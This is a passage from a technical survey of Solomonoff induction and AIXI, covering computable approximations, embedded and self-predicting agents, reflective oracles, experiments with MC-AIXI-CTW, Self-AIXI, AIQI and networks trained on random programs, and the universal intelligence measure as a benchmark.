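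A rough approximation can be computed much sooner by giving each program of $n$ bits a share $2^{-n}$ of the computing time. A 20-bit program then runs about a million times slower than it would alone, so one that needs a microsecond finishes in about a second. A 60-bit program that needs the same time alone takes about 36,500 years. In any realistic time, the approximation therefore reflects only programs that are both very short and fast.

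A limit-computable predictor can in principle do better than $M$, since given enough time it can compute $M$'s probabilities precisely enough to predict the sequence that Putnam's adversary builds against $M$. Ebtekar and colleagues show that this takes too long to matter in practice. If a predictor stops after a certain time, its lead over $M^q$ is at most the information its code contains about the data plus the number of bits needed to specify a sufficient stopping time, up to a constant. A stopping time as large as the $k$-th busy beaver number takes about $k$ bits to specify, so to gain a lead of 100 bits just by running longer, the predictor would have to run for roughly as long as the slowest 100-bit program that ever stops. The claim that no realistic predictor substantially outperforms $M^q$ therefore also holds for predictors that keep improving with time.

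### Computable substitutes and their price

Hutter also defined a computable version of AIXI, AIXItl, in his 2000 paper. It considers only programs of at most $l$ bits that take at most $t$ steps to choose an action. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of the reward it will bring. Choosing the highest estimate would favour programs that overestimate, so AIXItl first searches all proofs up to a fixed length and keeps only the programs that it proves never overestimate their reward, as measured by AIXI's mixture. Each time it acts, it runs all the remaining programs and takes the action with the highest estimate.

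Hutter proved that AIXItl does at least as well, by this measure, as any program within the same limits that has such a proof. Each action takes on the order of $t \cdot 2^l$ steps, not counting the search for proofs. With programs of 100 bits and 1,000 steps each, this is about $10^{33}$ steps, which would take 40 million years on a computer that performs $10^{18}$ steps per second. Requiring a proof also excludes programs that act well but whose estimates can't be proven cautious.

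The speed prior, which Schmidhuber proposed in 2002, makes the universal prior computable by penalising slow programs. A simple version is

$$S(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} \frac{2^{-\ell(p)}}{t(p,x)},$$

where $t(p,x)$ is the number of steps that program $p$ takes to print $x$. Doubling the running time costs as much as adding one bit to the program. (Schmidhuber's own version penalises length more heavily.) All programs that need more than a million steps add at most a millionth to the sum, so one knows in advance when to stop for any desired accuracy.

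This weakens the guarantee. If a program of $\ell$ bits prints the data in $t$ steps, the speed prior's total log loss is at most $\ell + \log_2 t$. For a 1,000-bit program that takes a million steps, the bound is about 1,020 bits instead of 1,000. The bound keeps growing with the data, but slowly. If the running time grows with the square of the data's length, each doubling of the data adds two bits.

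Putnam's argument applies to the speed prior because it is computable, but this seems to be a minor problem. The speed prior loses at least $n$ bits on the first $n$ symbols of the sequence built against it. By the bound above, any $\ell$-bit program therefore needs at least $2^{n-\ell}$ steps to print those symbols. Sequences that defeat the speed prior thus take exponentially long to produce, and a world that runs at a reasonable speed won't contain long stretches of them. The larger problem is the amount of computation the speed prior requires. Random-looking data of $n$ bits have a probability of around $2^{-n}$ or less, so a direct calculation has to follow programs for at least about $2^n$ steps before its ratios are accurate. This is infeasible even for a hundred bits, which is one reason researchers have instead trained neural networks to imitate $M$.

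### Why AIXI doesn't fit into its own world

AIXI's hypotheses are programs, and no program can compute AIXI, so its hypotheses don't include a world whose events depend on what an AIXI agent does. This is a problem when AIXI has to predict itself or another agent of the same kind, but not when the agent's own actions are inputs and everything else is computable, as in the coffee example.

Incomputability does limited harm to pure prediction, because the regret bound for log loss holds even in a world that contains the predictor. AIXI's guarantees are more fragile because they assume that the true environment is in the mixture.

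AIXI also has no adequate way to represent its own destruction. Suppose one button on the coffee machine short-circuits the computer that runs the agent, and the agent then presses buttons at random. AIXI can assign probabilities to the percepts that would follow each later press. But it still plans as if it will choose those presses well, so it overestimates the value of pressing the button that causes the short circuit.

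The closest thing to death in the theory is an environment that stops producing percepts. In an example from *On the Computability of AIXI*, one action gives a reward of 1 and then the environment ends. The other gives a smaller reward, for example 0.1, and no further reward in an environment that continues forever. The agent takes the 1 under the recursive definition, but it takes the 0.1 under Hutter's original definition, because there a reward counts only if the environment continues forever.

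The recursive definition assigns a value of zero to the time after an environment ends. An early end therefore has the lowest possible value when rewards range from 0 to 1, but the highest if the designer subtracts 1 from every reward, so that they range from −1 to 0. In an environment that never ends, this change would not affect what the agent does. Experience can't easily correct a mistaken attitude to danger, since an agent learns only from histories it survived.

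Wyeth and Hutter tried to make such complaints precise in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025). They focused on a variant of AIXI that predicts its own actions and percepts together, as one history. This is a natural way to treat the agent as part of the world, but it brings back the original problem, because the usual convergence guarantee doesn't cover the agent's actions if no program computes them.

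### The grain of truth problem

Suppose two AIXI agents go for coffee at the same time every day. There are two coffee machines, and the agents are rewarded only if they choose different ones. Each agent is part of the other's environment. Neither is guaranteed to learn how the other behaves, because no hypothesis in its mixture describes an AIXI agent.

Game theorists say that an agent's beliefs contain a grain of truth if they give the true environment a positive weight. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that agents whose beliefs have this property learn to predict each other in repeated games. Their behaviour then approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain by changing only their own strategy. It is hard to find a large class of hypotheses for which the condition holds.

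*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* explains why adding the missing hypothesis doesn't work. Suppose we add the second agent's policy to the first agent's list of hypotheses. This changes the first agent's beliefs, so it may act differently, and its new policy may be missing from the second agent's list. Adding that policy changes the second agent's policy, and so on. The class of hypotheses needs to already contain the best responses of agents whose hypotheses come from that class.

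### Reflective oracles

In computability theory, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program could answer. The oracle tape of earlier sections is a special case that supplies stored information. A halting oracle can tell whether any ordinary program stops, but it doesn't solve the grain of truth problem, because agents that use it can do things it can't answer questions about. Sterkenburg makes the same point about prediction: Putnam's construction also works against predictors that use a halting oracle.

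Benja Fallenstein and colleagues introduced a different kind of oracle, the reflective oracle, in 2015. It answers questions of the form "Is the probability that this machine outputs 1 greater than $p$?", where the machine may also query the oracle. Twenty such questions, each halving the range of possible values, determine a probability to within about a millionth.

A reflective oracle avoids contradictions about machines that query it because it may answer at random when the probability in question exactly equals the threshold $p$ it is compared with. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describes a "liar" machine that asks the oracle whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than one half, and then does the opposite. If the oracle always answers yes, the machine always outputs 0, and if it always answers no, the machine always outputs 1, so the answer is wrong in both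 cases. If the oracle instead flips a fair coin, the machine outputs 1 half the time, and neither answer is false. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that there is an oracle that is consistent in this way for all machines at once.

The same randomness defeats Putnam's adversary, a machine that queries the oracle to find which bit the universal predictor gives the higher probability, then outputs the other one. This machine is one of the predictor's own hypotheses, so on average the predictor can lose only a limited number of bits to it. After that, the predictor must give each bit a probability of one half, and the adversary's output depends on the oracle's random answers, so no other predictor could do better.

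With a reflective oracle, agents like AIXI can belong to the worlds they consider possible. Leike, Jessica Taylor and Fallenstein showed this in 2016 for agents that treat their own actions as inputs. They also proved that some reflective oracle is limit-computable, meaning that a program's guesses at its answers would eventually settle. $M$'s own predictions are limit-computable too, so the solution requires nothing stronger.

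### Agents that predict themselves

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* extends this to agents that predict their own actions. Its hypotheses are "universes", which are programs that print both the agent's actions and its percepts. The paper gives two ways to ensure that the hypotheses include universes containing such agents.

One approach uses reflective oracles, which let agents have different priors and plan over an endless future. But when a machine never produces an output, the oracle assigns the missing probability to 0 or 1 arbitrarily, so part of the mixture is unrelated to the complexity of the programs.

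The other uses a new oracle that answers questions only about one universal predictor, which is itself a mixture over machines that consult this oracle. Machines that stop producing output contribute nothing further to the predictions, as in ordinary Solomonoff induction. This approach requires all agents to share the same prior and limits how many questions each may ask per action. They can therefore plan only a limited number of steps ahead, and only approximately. If the number of steps grows without limit and the approximation error shrinks to zero, the agents' behaviour approaches an equilibrium in which each acts almost optimally given its own beliefs about the universe, which includes the agent itself.

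The paper proves that, for some reference machine and some computable environment, an agent that plans a fixed number of steps ahead never comes to act optimally by its own beliefs, even though the truth is among its hypotheses. The proof adapts the dogmatic priors that can trap ordinary AIXI. It also refutes a conjecture about Self-AIXI, an earlier agent that predicts its own actions and looks one step ahead. A richer class of hypotheses therefore doesn't remove the dependence on the reference machine.

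An agent that predicts itself can also treat its own actions as evidence about the environment, which AIXI never does. Suppose two copies of the same program play a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0. An agent that treats the other's choice as fixed will defect, since defecting scores more in either case. But if the agent thinks the other will match its choice with probability $q$, whichever choice it makes, its expected score is $3q$ for cooperating and $5 - 4q$ for defecting. Cooperation is then better when $q$ is above 5/7, or about 71%.

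Such beliefs arise from the preference for short programs. A universe with two copies of one agent has a shorter description than a universe with two unrelated agents, because the agent's code needs to appear only once. The paper proves that the universal prior links an agent's policy to its environment in this way on every reference machine, although the strength of the link depends on the machine.

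Whether this is an improvement depends on where the correlation comes from. Counting its own actions as evidence helps an agent that faces a copy of itself. But such an agent may also leave its umbrella at home because people tend to do that when the weather is good. AIXI avoids this mistake by treating its actions as inputs. Philosophers disagree about which way of deciding is rational, and a theorem about hypotheses can't resolve that disagreement.

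Every program that runs on a real machine is computable, so the hypotheses of Solomonoff induction can include a world full of language models, verifiers and the people who use them, but not the ideal predictor itself. A real agent that tries to predict its own copies faces a milder, practical limit, because it can't simulate them in full and still have computing time left to choose an action.

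## What has been built in the image of the ideal, and how well does it work?

AIXItl and the speed prior are computable but far too slow to use, so the systems people have run are looser approximations of the ideal. Some are agents that consider a much smaller set of hypotheses instead of all programs. Others are neural networks trained to imitate the ideal predictor. The agents have learned to play small games almost perfectly, and the networks match the best possible predictor on simple kinds of data. The evidence that ordinary language models approximate Solomonoff induction is much weaker.

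### A small AIXI that learns games

*A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) describes an early working version of AIXI, called MC-AIXI-CTW. It replaces the mixture of all programs with context-tree weighting, and full planning with a search through randomly sampled futures.

The agent's hypotheses are trees that predict the next bit from the most recent bits of the history. One tree might use only the last bit, while another uses the last three bits if the last one was a 1. For each recent past that a tree distinguishes, it counts the zeros and ones that followed. If $k$ of those $n$ bits were ones, the probability that the next bit is a 1 is $(k+\tfrac12)/(n+1)$, much like Laplace's method.

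There are 458,330 such trees that look back at most five bits, and about 210 billion that look back at most six. The agent can still average over all of them, because the average has a simple recursive form. In the notation of *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010), the value at a context $n$ is

$$P_w^n = \tfrac12\,\mathrm{Pr}_{kt}(n) + \tfrac12\,P_w^{n0}\,P_w^{n1}.$$

The first term is the probability that the simple count assigns to all the bits that followed this context. The second covers the trees that split this context according to whether the bit before it is 0 or 1. At the maximum depth, only the first term remains. Each split halves a tree's weight, just as each extra bit halves a program's weight in $M$, so larger trees get less weight. A new bit changes only one context at each depth, so updating the whole average takes very little computation.

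Suppose the history is a 1 followed by 01010101, and trees may use at most the previous bit to predict the next one. The tree that ignores the past uses only the totals, four zeros and four ones, and assigns the eight bits a probability of about 0.1%. In this history a 1 follows every 0 and a 0 follows every 1, so the tree that uses the previous bit assigns the same eight bits 7.5%. That tree therefore has 98.6% of the weight, and the mixture gives an 89% probability that the next bit is 0.

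To choose an action, the agent samples possible futures from this mixture and compares their average rewards. It looks only 2 to 12 steps ahead, depending on the game. AIXI needs no special rule for exploring because it plans over its whole life, but an agent with such a short horizon misses much of the later benefit of what it could learn by exploring. So Veness and colleagues made the agent act at random at least nine times in ten at the start of training, and gradually less often after that.

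They tested it on nine games without telling it the rules. In eight of them it came close to optimal play, with these resources:

| Game | Steps of experience | Futures sampled per action | Seconds per action | Average reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional maze | 5,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 500 | 0.5 | 1.28 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 25,000 | 10.6 | 1.12 |
| Extended tiger | 50,000 | 25,000 | 12.6 | 3.97 |
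| 4×4 grid | 25,000 | 500 | 0.3 | 0.24 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 | 0.60 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| Kuhn poker | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.06 |

Kuhn poker is a three-card game. The best possible average against an opponent who plays perfectly is 1/18, or about 0.056, which rounds to the agent's score.

In rock-paper-scissors, the opponent always repeats rock after winning with it and otherwise plays at random. The best strategy is to play scissors until the opponent wins with rock, and then play paper. The wins and losses with scissors cancel out on average, and one round in four is a certain win with paper. The optimal average is therefore 0.25, which the agent achieved.

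Most of these games required little planning. Veness and colleagues also tried a simpler planner, which compared only the first actions and assumed random play afterwards. It scored about the same in most games. The main exception was extended tiger, where the agent has to listen while sitting to learn which of two doors hides a tiger, then stand up before opening a door. The simpler planner averaged −0.97 in that game, compared with 3.97 for the full search.

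The ninth game was a version of Pacman in which the agent saw only its immediate surroundings. The game has about $10^{60}$ states, and nobody knows the optimal strategy. The agent learned to avoid walls, look for food and run from ghosts. It didn't learn to chase ghosts after eating a power pill, and it sometimes moved erratically in long, empty corridors.

The main limitation is the agent's short memory. Each step of Pacman takes 26 bits to record, and the trees used at most the last 96 bits, which is less than four steps. An agent that remembers only four presses of the coffee machine can't learn that every tenth press fails. Solomonoff induction would learn this quickly, because a very short program can produce the pattern.

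The theory covers environments where the next percept depends only on a fixed number of recent steps. If the trees can express the environment, the average squared error of the agent's value estimates after $b$ steps shrinks roughly as $(\log b)/b$. Veness and colleagues also argue that if the agent can always recover from mistakes, its average reward approaches the optimum, but they concede that the argument isn't completely rigorous.

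### Learning from one's own decisions

AIXI plans from scratch at every step and discards the work afterwards. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) defines an agent, Self-AIXI, that avoids this waste. It has a mixture of environments, like AIXI's, and a second mixture that predicts its own actions. For each possible action, Self-AIXI estimates the reward it would get by taking that action now and then behaving as predicted, and it takes the action with the highest estimate. The second mixture then learns from that choice, so later estimates assume better behaviour.

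In the earlier example with two presses left, AIXI tries button B because it can return to button A if B gives no reward. Suppose Self-AIXI expects its second press to be random. Then pressing B first is worth 0.45 and pressing A first is worth 0.55, so it presses A. Once it has learned to expect a sensible second press, pressing B first is worth 0.64 and pressing A first is worth 0.60, so it presses B. Self-AIXI makes the same choice as AIXI without searching through possible futures, but only after it has learned to predict its own actions well.

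Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI's expected reward approaches AIXI's if the agent's own policy is among those it considers possible, and if no single unusual action leads to situations where the agent does much worse than usual. They conjecture that the second condition holds except in exotic cases, but *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* shows by counterexample that such an agent can fail on some reference machines. Kim and Lee prove that Self-AIXI becomes nearly optimal without the second condition if it occasionally takes random actions.

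Catt and colleagues tested something more modest than the theory, a change to how MC-AIXI-CTW samples possible futures. The original agent filled these futures with random actions, while the new one used context-tree weighting to predict its own actions. After 10,000 steps, the new agent averaged 1.08 in the cheese maze, compared with −1.0 for the original. It averaged 0.5 compared with −0.29 in tiger, and 0.24 compared with 0.0 on the 4×4 grid. The two agents did not differ significantly in rock-paper-scissors or Kuhn poker.

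These results come from one run per game, and both agents still used a tree search. In the 2009 tests, the original agent mastered the cheese maze in only 2,500 steps, and nearly nine in ten of its actions during those steps were random. In the later test, the expected number of random actions was only about 200 for the whole run. The self-model clearly helped under those conditions, but perhaps mainly because both agents explored so little.

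### Predicting reward without a model of the world

AIQI, the agent that Kim and Lee introduced in 2026, predicts its return, the discounted reward it will collect over the next $H$ steps, rather than its observations. Each hypothesis is a program that takes the history and a proposed action and gives probabilities for the return. AIQI averages these hypotheses by Bayes' rule and picks the action with the highest expected return, except that it chooses a small share of its actions at random.

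The agent doesn't know a return until $H$ steps later, so it can't add the latest returns to its history. Kim and Lee solve this by inserting a return only once every $N$ steps, where $N$ is at least $H$. They rotate through $N$ separate predictors, so all the past returns of the one in use are known.

AIQI's value provably comes within any chosen $\varepsilon$ of the best value still achievable and stays there, with probability one. The proof requires the true distribution of returns to be among the hypotheses, which reflective oracles can ensure. For a discount factor of 0.9 and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1, the theorem requires at least 1,000 possible values of the return, a horizon of 66 steps, one return every 104 steps and random actions at most 0.1% of the time.

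AIXI lacks AIQI's guarantee because it may stop exploring too early. But that guarantee, like Thompson sampling's, does not protect against traps, and an agent that keeps taking random actions will eventually fall into any trap it can reach.

AIQI can also draw the wrong lesson from another agent's behaviour. Suppose a colleague often grinds expensive beans but usually forgets to add water. In the record, grinding beans is followed by low returns, so AIQI would avoid it, even though grinding them and adding water makes the best coffee. AIXI could learn from the same record how the machine works and plan both steps. Kim and Lee prove with a similar example that AIQI may fail to learn a good policy from another agent's history in cases where AIXI succeeds.

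Experiments compared AIQI with MC-AIXI-CTW in rock-paper-scissors, Kuhn poker and the 4×4 grid, with eight runs each. Both agents used context-tree weighting. AIQI did better in all three games within limited computing time, because it doesn't have to simulate futures. However, MC-AIXI-CTW could sample only 40 futures per action on the grid, compared with the 500 it had used to reach near-optimal play. The tested version of AIQI also didn't meet the theorem's conditions, as it used only 9 or 13 possible returns and horizons of 2 to 12 steps.

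### Training networks on random programs

Context-tree weighting is fast because it considers only a limited class of hypotheses. In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues tried to keep a much larger class by doing most of the computation in advance. They ran random programs on a universal machine and trained neural networks to predict the outputs.

Suppose the training data contain many program outputs that begin with 010101, and 99.2% of them continue with a 0. A network that minimises log loss will predict a 0 with 99.2% probability, even though it never sees the programs. If random bits generate the programs, these frequencies are the predictions of the universal prior. With enough capacity and data, a successfully trained network would therefore learn Solomonoff induction.

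Some programs run forever and some outputs never end, so Grau-Moya and colleagues stopped each program after 1,000 steps or 256 symbols and limited it to 200 memory cells. They prove that the predictions approach those of the rescaled universal prior as these limits and the amount of data grow. They also prove that programs drawn from any computable distribution, not just from fair coin flips, still produce the universal prior of some machine, provided the distribution gives every finite program a positive probability and infinitely long programs none. Choosing a better distribution made interesting outputs 137 times as common.

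The researchers trained five kinds of network, including Transformers (the design behind today's language models) and LSTMs (an older design that reads a sequence one symbol at a time). Each came in three sizes and was trained on 64 million sequences. The researchers used three sources of data to test different abilities.

The first source consisted of random trees like those in MC-AIXI-CTW. Context-tree weighting is the best possible predictor for this source, so the networks could be compared with an exact optimum. The largest Transformer and the largest LSTM matched it. This is the strongest evidence in the study, because it shows that ordinary training can produce the predictions of a Bayesian mixture over a very large number of hypotheses.

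The second source was a set of 15 algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing a string. Larger networks did better, and the largest Transformer did best. But when the sequences were four times as long as those in training, the Transformers failed on both the trees and the algorithmic tasks. LSTMs performed best on the longer sequences from the trees.

Nobody can compute the ideal predictions for the outputs of random programs, so Grau-Moya and colleagues compared their networks with an upper bound on the ideal predictor's log loss. They took the program behind each output, removed useless instructions and converted the shortened program's prior probability to bits. Every network's log loss was below this bound, which takes some skill because the networks weren't given the program. But $M$ adds up the probabilities of all the programs that print the same output, so its loss is also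 below the bound by an unknown amount, and the result doesn't show how close the networks came to the ideal.

Some of what the networks learned from random programs carried over to other data. The Transformers were slightly more accurate than a random predictor on the algorithmic tasks, and the LSTMs improved most on the trees.

### Choosing more useful programs

Most random programs print nothing worth learning. In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) therefore trained one network to write programs and another to predict their outputs. Both networks start from random weights, and neither trains on text, images or any other real-world data.

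Rewarding the generator simply for outputs that are hard to predict fails, because a program can always add random bytes. Cowsik and colleagues instead reward a program if learning from its output would move the predictor's weights in the direction they have been moving since halfway through the run so far. Outputs that the predictor already predicts well barely move the weights, and random bytes move them in unrelated directions, so both earn little reward. A penalty also keeps the generator close to a prior that favours short programs.

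The generator had found programs that print geometric sequences by round 256 of training, and Fibonacci, quadratic and cubic sequences by round 512. The 164 million programs drawn from the fixed prior printed no recognisable mathematical sequences except arithmetic ones, like 1, 3, 5, 7. Judging by that sample, the fixed prior would have needed more than 53,000 rounds to produce the other kinds.

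The predictor then had to predict real data it had never trained on, including web text, photographs, speech, music, DNA and computer code. Its loss fell steadily as the amount of computation $C$ grew, roughly following

$$L(C) = E + A\,C^{-\alpha}.$$

For web text, $\alpha$ was 0.123, so ten times as much computation removes about a quarter of the loss above the floor $E$. Earlier studies that trained directly on text reported exponents of 0.048 to 0.099, or reductions of about 10% to 20%. For code and formal mathematics, the self-play exponents were lower than those from direct training.

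Even with a similar exponent, a network trained without real data has a higher floor on the loss it can reach, because it can't learn the name of the French president from more computation. Cowsik and colleagues distinguish such contingent facts from general patterns like copying and nesting, which a network can learn from programs alone. They also used real text and DNA to choose training settings such as the learning rate, so the training did depend on a little information about real data.

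After enough examples, the self-play network approached 100% accuracy at reversing strings and looking up paired items. When it had to add numbers, it got the lower four bits right after about four examples and the upper four after about eight. A network trained on programs from the fixed prior improved much more slowly and showed little ability to learn new tasks from examples in its input. The fixed prior is good enough for Solomonoff induction, which assumes unlimited computation, but when computation is limited, the choice of training programs matters a great deal.

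Training on strings from a hand-designed grammar still worked better for text and code, while self-play was better for images, music and speech. Self-play also works as preparation for ordinary training. After self-play, a network with 24.4 million parameters needed 320 million tokens of audio to finish training, compared with 496 million from a random start. For images, it needed 421 million instead of 588 million. These figures exclude the computation used for self-play, and the difference in loss had narrowed considerably by the end of training. The models are also tiny by current standards, and nobody knows whether the effect holds at the scale of today's language models.

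### Finding the short program

Another way to bring a network closer to the ideal is to change what training minimises. Ordinary training minimises only the log loss on the data. The minimum description length principle adds the number of bits needed to describe the network, but there are many ways to count those bits, and a poor choice can give a simple rule a long description.

Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025) prove in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* that there are good ways to describe Transformers that classify an input. They construct a Transformer that works as an interpreter. Most of its weights are fixed, and special tokens before the input contain the program it runs. Describing such a network takes the length of the program plus a constant. As the number of layers and special tokens grows, the shortest total description therefore becomes as short as that of the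 best program, up to a constant.

They then tested a practical version on parity, the task of deciding whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones. A random guess is right about half the time.

| Starting weights | What training minimised | Bits to describe the network | Accuracy on training data | Accuracy on longer strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Log loss only | Not measured | 100% | 56.4% |
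| Random | Total description length | 2,800,000 | 100% | 60.4% |
| Set by hand | Total description length | 870 | 100% | 100% |

The new objective scores the correct solution far better, as its description is about 3,200 times shorter. But training from random weights never found it. In a smaller network, Shaw and colleagues traced a similar failure to the scheme for encoding the weights. The hand-made solution used a few distinct values that have short encodings, while training had merged them into one broad cluster. Their theorem guarantees that a good minimum exists, but not that current training methods can reach it.

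### Do language models approximate Solomonoff induction?

Like Solomonoff induction, language models predict the next symbol from everything before it, and their training minimises log loss, although nobody designed them to approximate Solomonoff induction. In *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, Wan and Mei (2025) claim to prove that they do approximate it.

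*Language Modeling Is Compression*, by Delétang and colleagues, treats a language model as a way to compress data. A method called arithmetic coding gives text a shorter code the more likely the model finds it, and the code's length is close to the model's total log loss. If a model gives each of 1,000 tokens a probability of 1/8, the text compresses to about 3,000 bits, and anyone with the same model can recover it exactly.

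Wan and Mei turn this compressed text into a program. The program contains the code, the number of tokens to decode and a random seed for continuing the text. The language model itself is part of the reference machine, so its weights don't count towards the program's length $\ell$. Adding up $2^{-\ell}$ over the programs for all seeds gives $\overline{M}(x)$. This can't exceed $M(x)$, because the sum for $M$ includes these programs and many others. Training the model shortens the codes and so raises $\overline{M}$ towards $M$.

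This much is correct, but it isn't specific to language models. Laplace's method can also compress data, so the same construction would give a lower bound on $M$ for it. Building the weights into the reference machine also hides the large number of bits needed to write them out.

Wan and Mei then conclude that the language model's predictions approximate those of $M$. This doesn't follow, because a lower bound on $M$ can predict the opposite of what $M$ predicts. In the earlier example with 010101, suppose we keep only the 12-bit program that switches to ones. Its weight is a valid lower bound on $M(010101)$, but the program predicts a 1 with certainty, while $M$ gives a 0 a probability of 99.2%. The calculation shows only that $\overline{M}$ makes the same predictions as the language model, apart from a factor that is the same for every token, which is true by construction.

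The bound also gets worse with longer text. In their calculation, the code takes two bits per token more than the model's log loss. After 1,000 tokens, $\overline{M}$ is lower than the model's own probability for the text by a factor of at least $2^{2000}$, whereas $M$ can be lower by at most a constant factor. This flaw is easy to fix with ordinary arithmetic coding, which wastes only about two bits on the whole text, but the gap between the model's predictions and those of $M$ would remain.

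Their experiments don't test the claim directly either. They used the theory to choose examples for a language model's prompt, picking those where the model had little confidence in the correct answer. On tasks such as detecting spam, recognising emotions and sorting news, this worked better than picking examples where the model was confident, especially for smaller models. The finding is useful, but we could expect it from any learner that gains more from examples it hasn't mastered.

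Better evidence for a similarity comes from research on why large networks generalise. Ebtekar and colleagues find a theorem about wide networks more promising than the common explanation that neural networks can approximate any function, since histograms can do that too. In a wide network with random weights, functions that a much narrower network could also compute come up disproportionately often. Narrow networks can encode small logical circuits, so they are related to short programs. A random search for weights that fit the data is therefore more likely to end with a simple function. However, language models learn by gradually adjusting their weights, which the theorem doesn't cover.

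Sterkenburg discusses a similar study of small networks, which found "an interesting qualitative similarity" to Solomonoff induction. The researchers hoped to learn from the optimality of Solomonoff induction, but he doubts that the theory will help, because any real predictor has its own computable measure of simplicity and doesn't inherit the guarantees of an uncomputable one. He seems right about the guarantees. A bias towards simple functions may explain why a network generalises well, but it doesn't show that the network will predict about as well as every short program.

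*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) objects that minimising log loss doesn't introduce a mixture over programs. More computation only solves the same problem more accurately, with the same data and the same kind of network. On this view, much of a language model's success at prediction comes from the people who designed it and selected its training text. For networks trained on random programs, that contribution comes from the program generator instead.

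This is a good argument that likelihood training alone doesn't produce universal induction. But a model that relies on human text could still resemble the ideal, since the predictor $M^q$ also uses whatever information is on its oracle tape. A more important test is whether the model predicts as well as short programs that have access to the same data. Small Transformers failed to do so in Shaw and colleagues' parity test. A few instructions are enough to compute parity, so the ideal predictor would make only a limited number of mistakes, however long the strings were. The Transformer with ordinary training got nearly half of the longer strings wrong, and with its weights frozen, there is no limit on how many more mistakes it will make.

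## Is an uncomputable ideal a useful benchmark?

Solomonoff induction can serve as a benchmark because it marks the best result that any predictor could be expected to reach with given information, and people can sometimes estimate that result without running it. In the parity test, for example, it would beat the Transformer because a very short program computes parity. But people can't run it on a test to get an exact score, as they can with another model.

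### A scale with AIXI at the top

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter turned the ideal into a scale in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and they include every computable environment in the range. The score of an agent $\pi$ is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu},$$

where $E$ is the set of computable environments and $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the total reward that the agent can expect in environment $\mu$. No environment may pay out more than 1 in total, so the sum is finite and needs no discount factor.

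One of Legg and Hutter's examples is a game in which the agent guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show. If the coins are fair, always guessing one head wins half the rounds, and no strategy does better. If the coins are heavily biased, that strategy does poorly, and an agent that keeps count and adapts will overtake it. Agents with this kind of flexibility score higher on the measure. Legg and Hutter note that the chess champion Garry Kasparov would still have been formidable under changed rules, while the chess computer Deep Blue would have been useless until people reprogrammed it.

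A simple environment counts for much more than a complex one. An environment with a complexity of 10 bits has a weight of about a thousandth, and one with 20 bits has about a millionth. Gaining 0.01 in the first therefore adds about ten times as much to the score as going from 0 to 1 in the second. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that environments of up to 100 bits determine the score almost completely, although nearly all environments are more complex than that. Any single complex environment does add very little, but each extra bit also roughly doubles the number of environments, so the complex ones together may still matter.

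AIXI has the highest possible score because the measure is the same weighted average that AIXI maximises. This holds only if both use the same reference machine. On a machine with a dogmatic prior, an agent that always presses the hot-water button could score close to the top. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) mentions a suggestion by Legg and Hutter to use the universal machine with the fewest internal states. That would settle the choice of machine, but it wouldn't show that the resulting scale is right. No one can calculate a real agent's score either, which is why *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) calls the measure unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly.

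*From AGI to ASI* uses the measure to place human-level AI, superintelligence and AIXI on one continuum, with AIXI as the endpoint. Human-level AI matches the median person on most cognitive tasks. On almost any task, a superintelligence outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working for ten years with 2010 technology. The paper uses the measure only to support the idea that intelligence comes in degrees and extends far beyond the human level, not as a literal score.

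The paper also says that, for a fair comparison, a trained language model should compete against an AIXI agent that has seen the same training data, because AIXI is a learning method. A specialised system may still win on a narrow set of tests, but AIXI eventually overtakes it as the tests broaden towards all computable tasks. The paper concedes that an average over all computable worlds may not be what matters in ours, and that limiting the tests to tasks of human interest would invalidate many of AIXI's guarantees. AIXI shows that the scale has a top, but not how far below it people and current models are.

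### Is the algorithm at fault, or the data?

Ebtekar and colleagues propose a more practical use, which is to find out why a learning system fails. If a classifier makes a mistake that $M^q$, the ideal predictor with access to background information, would avoid after the same training, a better general-purpose algorithm may be able to avoid it too. If $M^q$ would make the same mistake, the problem is a lack of data or background information rather than the algorithm, and developers need to supply more.

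Their classifier tells water birds from land birds by the water in the background. Suppose 5% of the training photos show a bird against the wrong background, a rule that detects water takes 200 bits, and a rule that recognises the birds takes 5,000. The water rule treats the unusual photos as random exceptions, which adds about 0.29 bits per photo to its loss. The bird rule classifies every photo correctly. The table shows each rule's length plus its loss on the photos, and the ideal predictor gives more weight to the rule with the lower total.

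| Training data | Water rule | Bird rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 photos | 486 bits | 5,000 bits |
| 100,000 photos | 28,800 bits | 5,000 bits |
| 1,000 photos, with image models on the oracle tape | 366 bits | 90 bits |

With 1,000 photos, the ideal would also look for water. The classifier's rule is then the best one its data support, and a better algorithm wouldn't help unless its designer built in some knowledge of birds. With 100,000 photos, the ideal would recognise the birds, so a classifier that still looks for water is failing to use evidence in its data. In the last row, programs can look up existing image models, which shortens the water rule to 80 bits and the bird rule to 90. A thousand photos are now enough, so the developers could start from an existing model instead of collecting 99,000 more photos.

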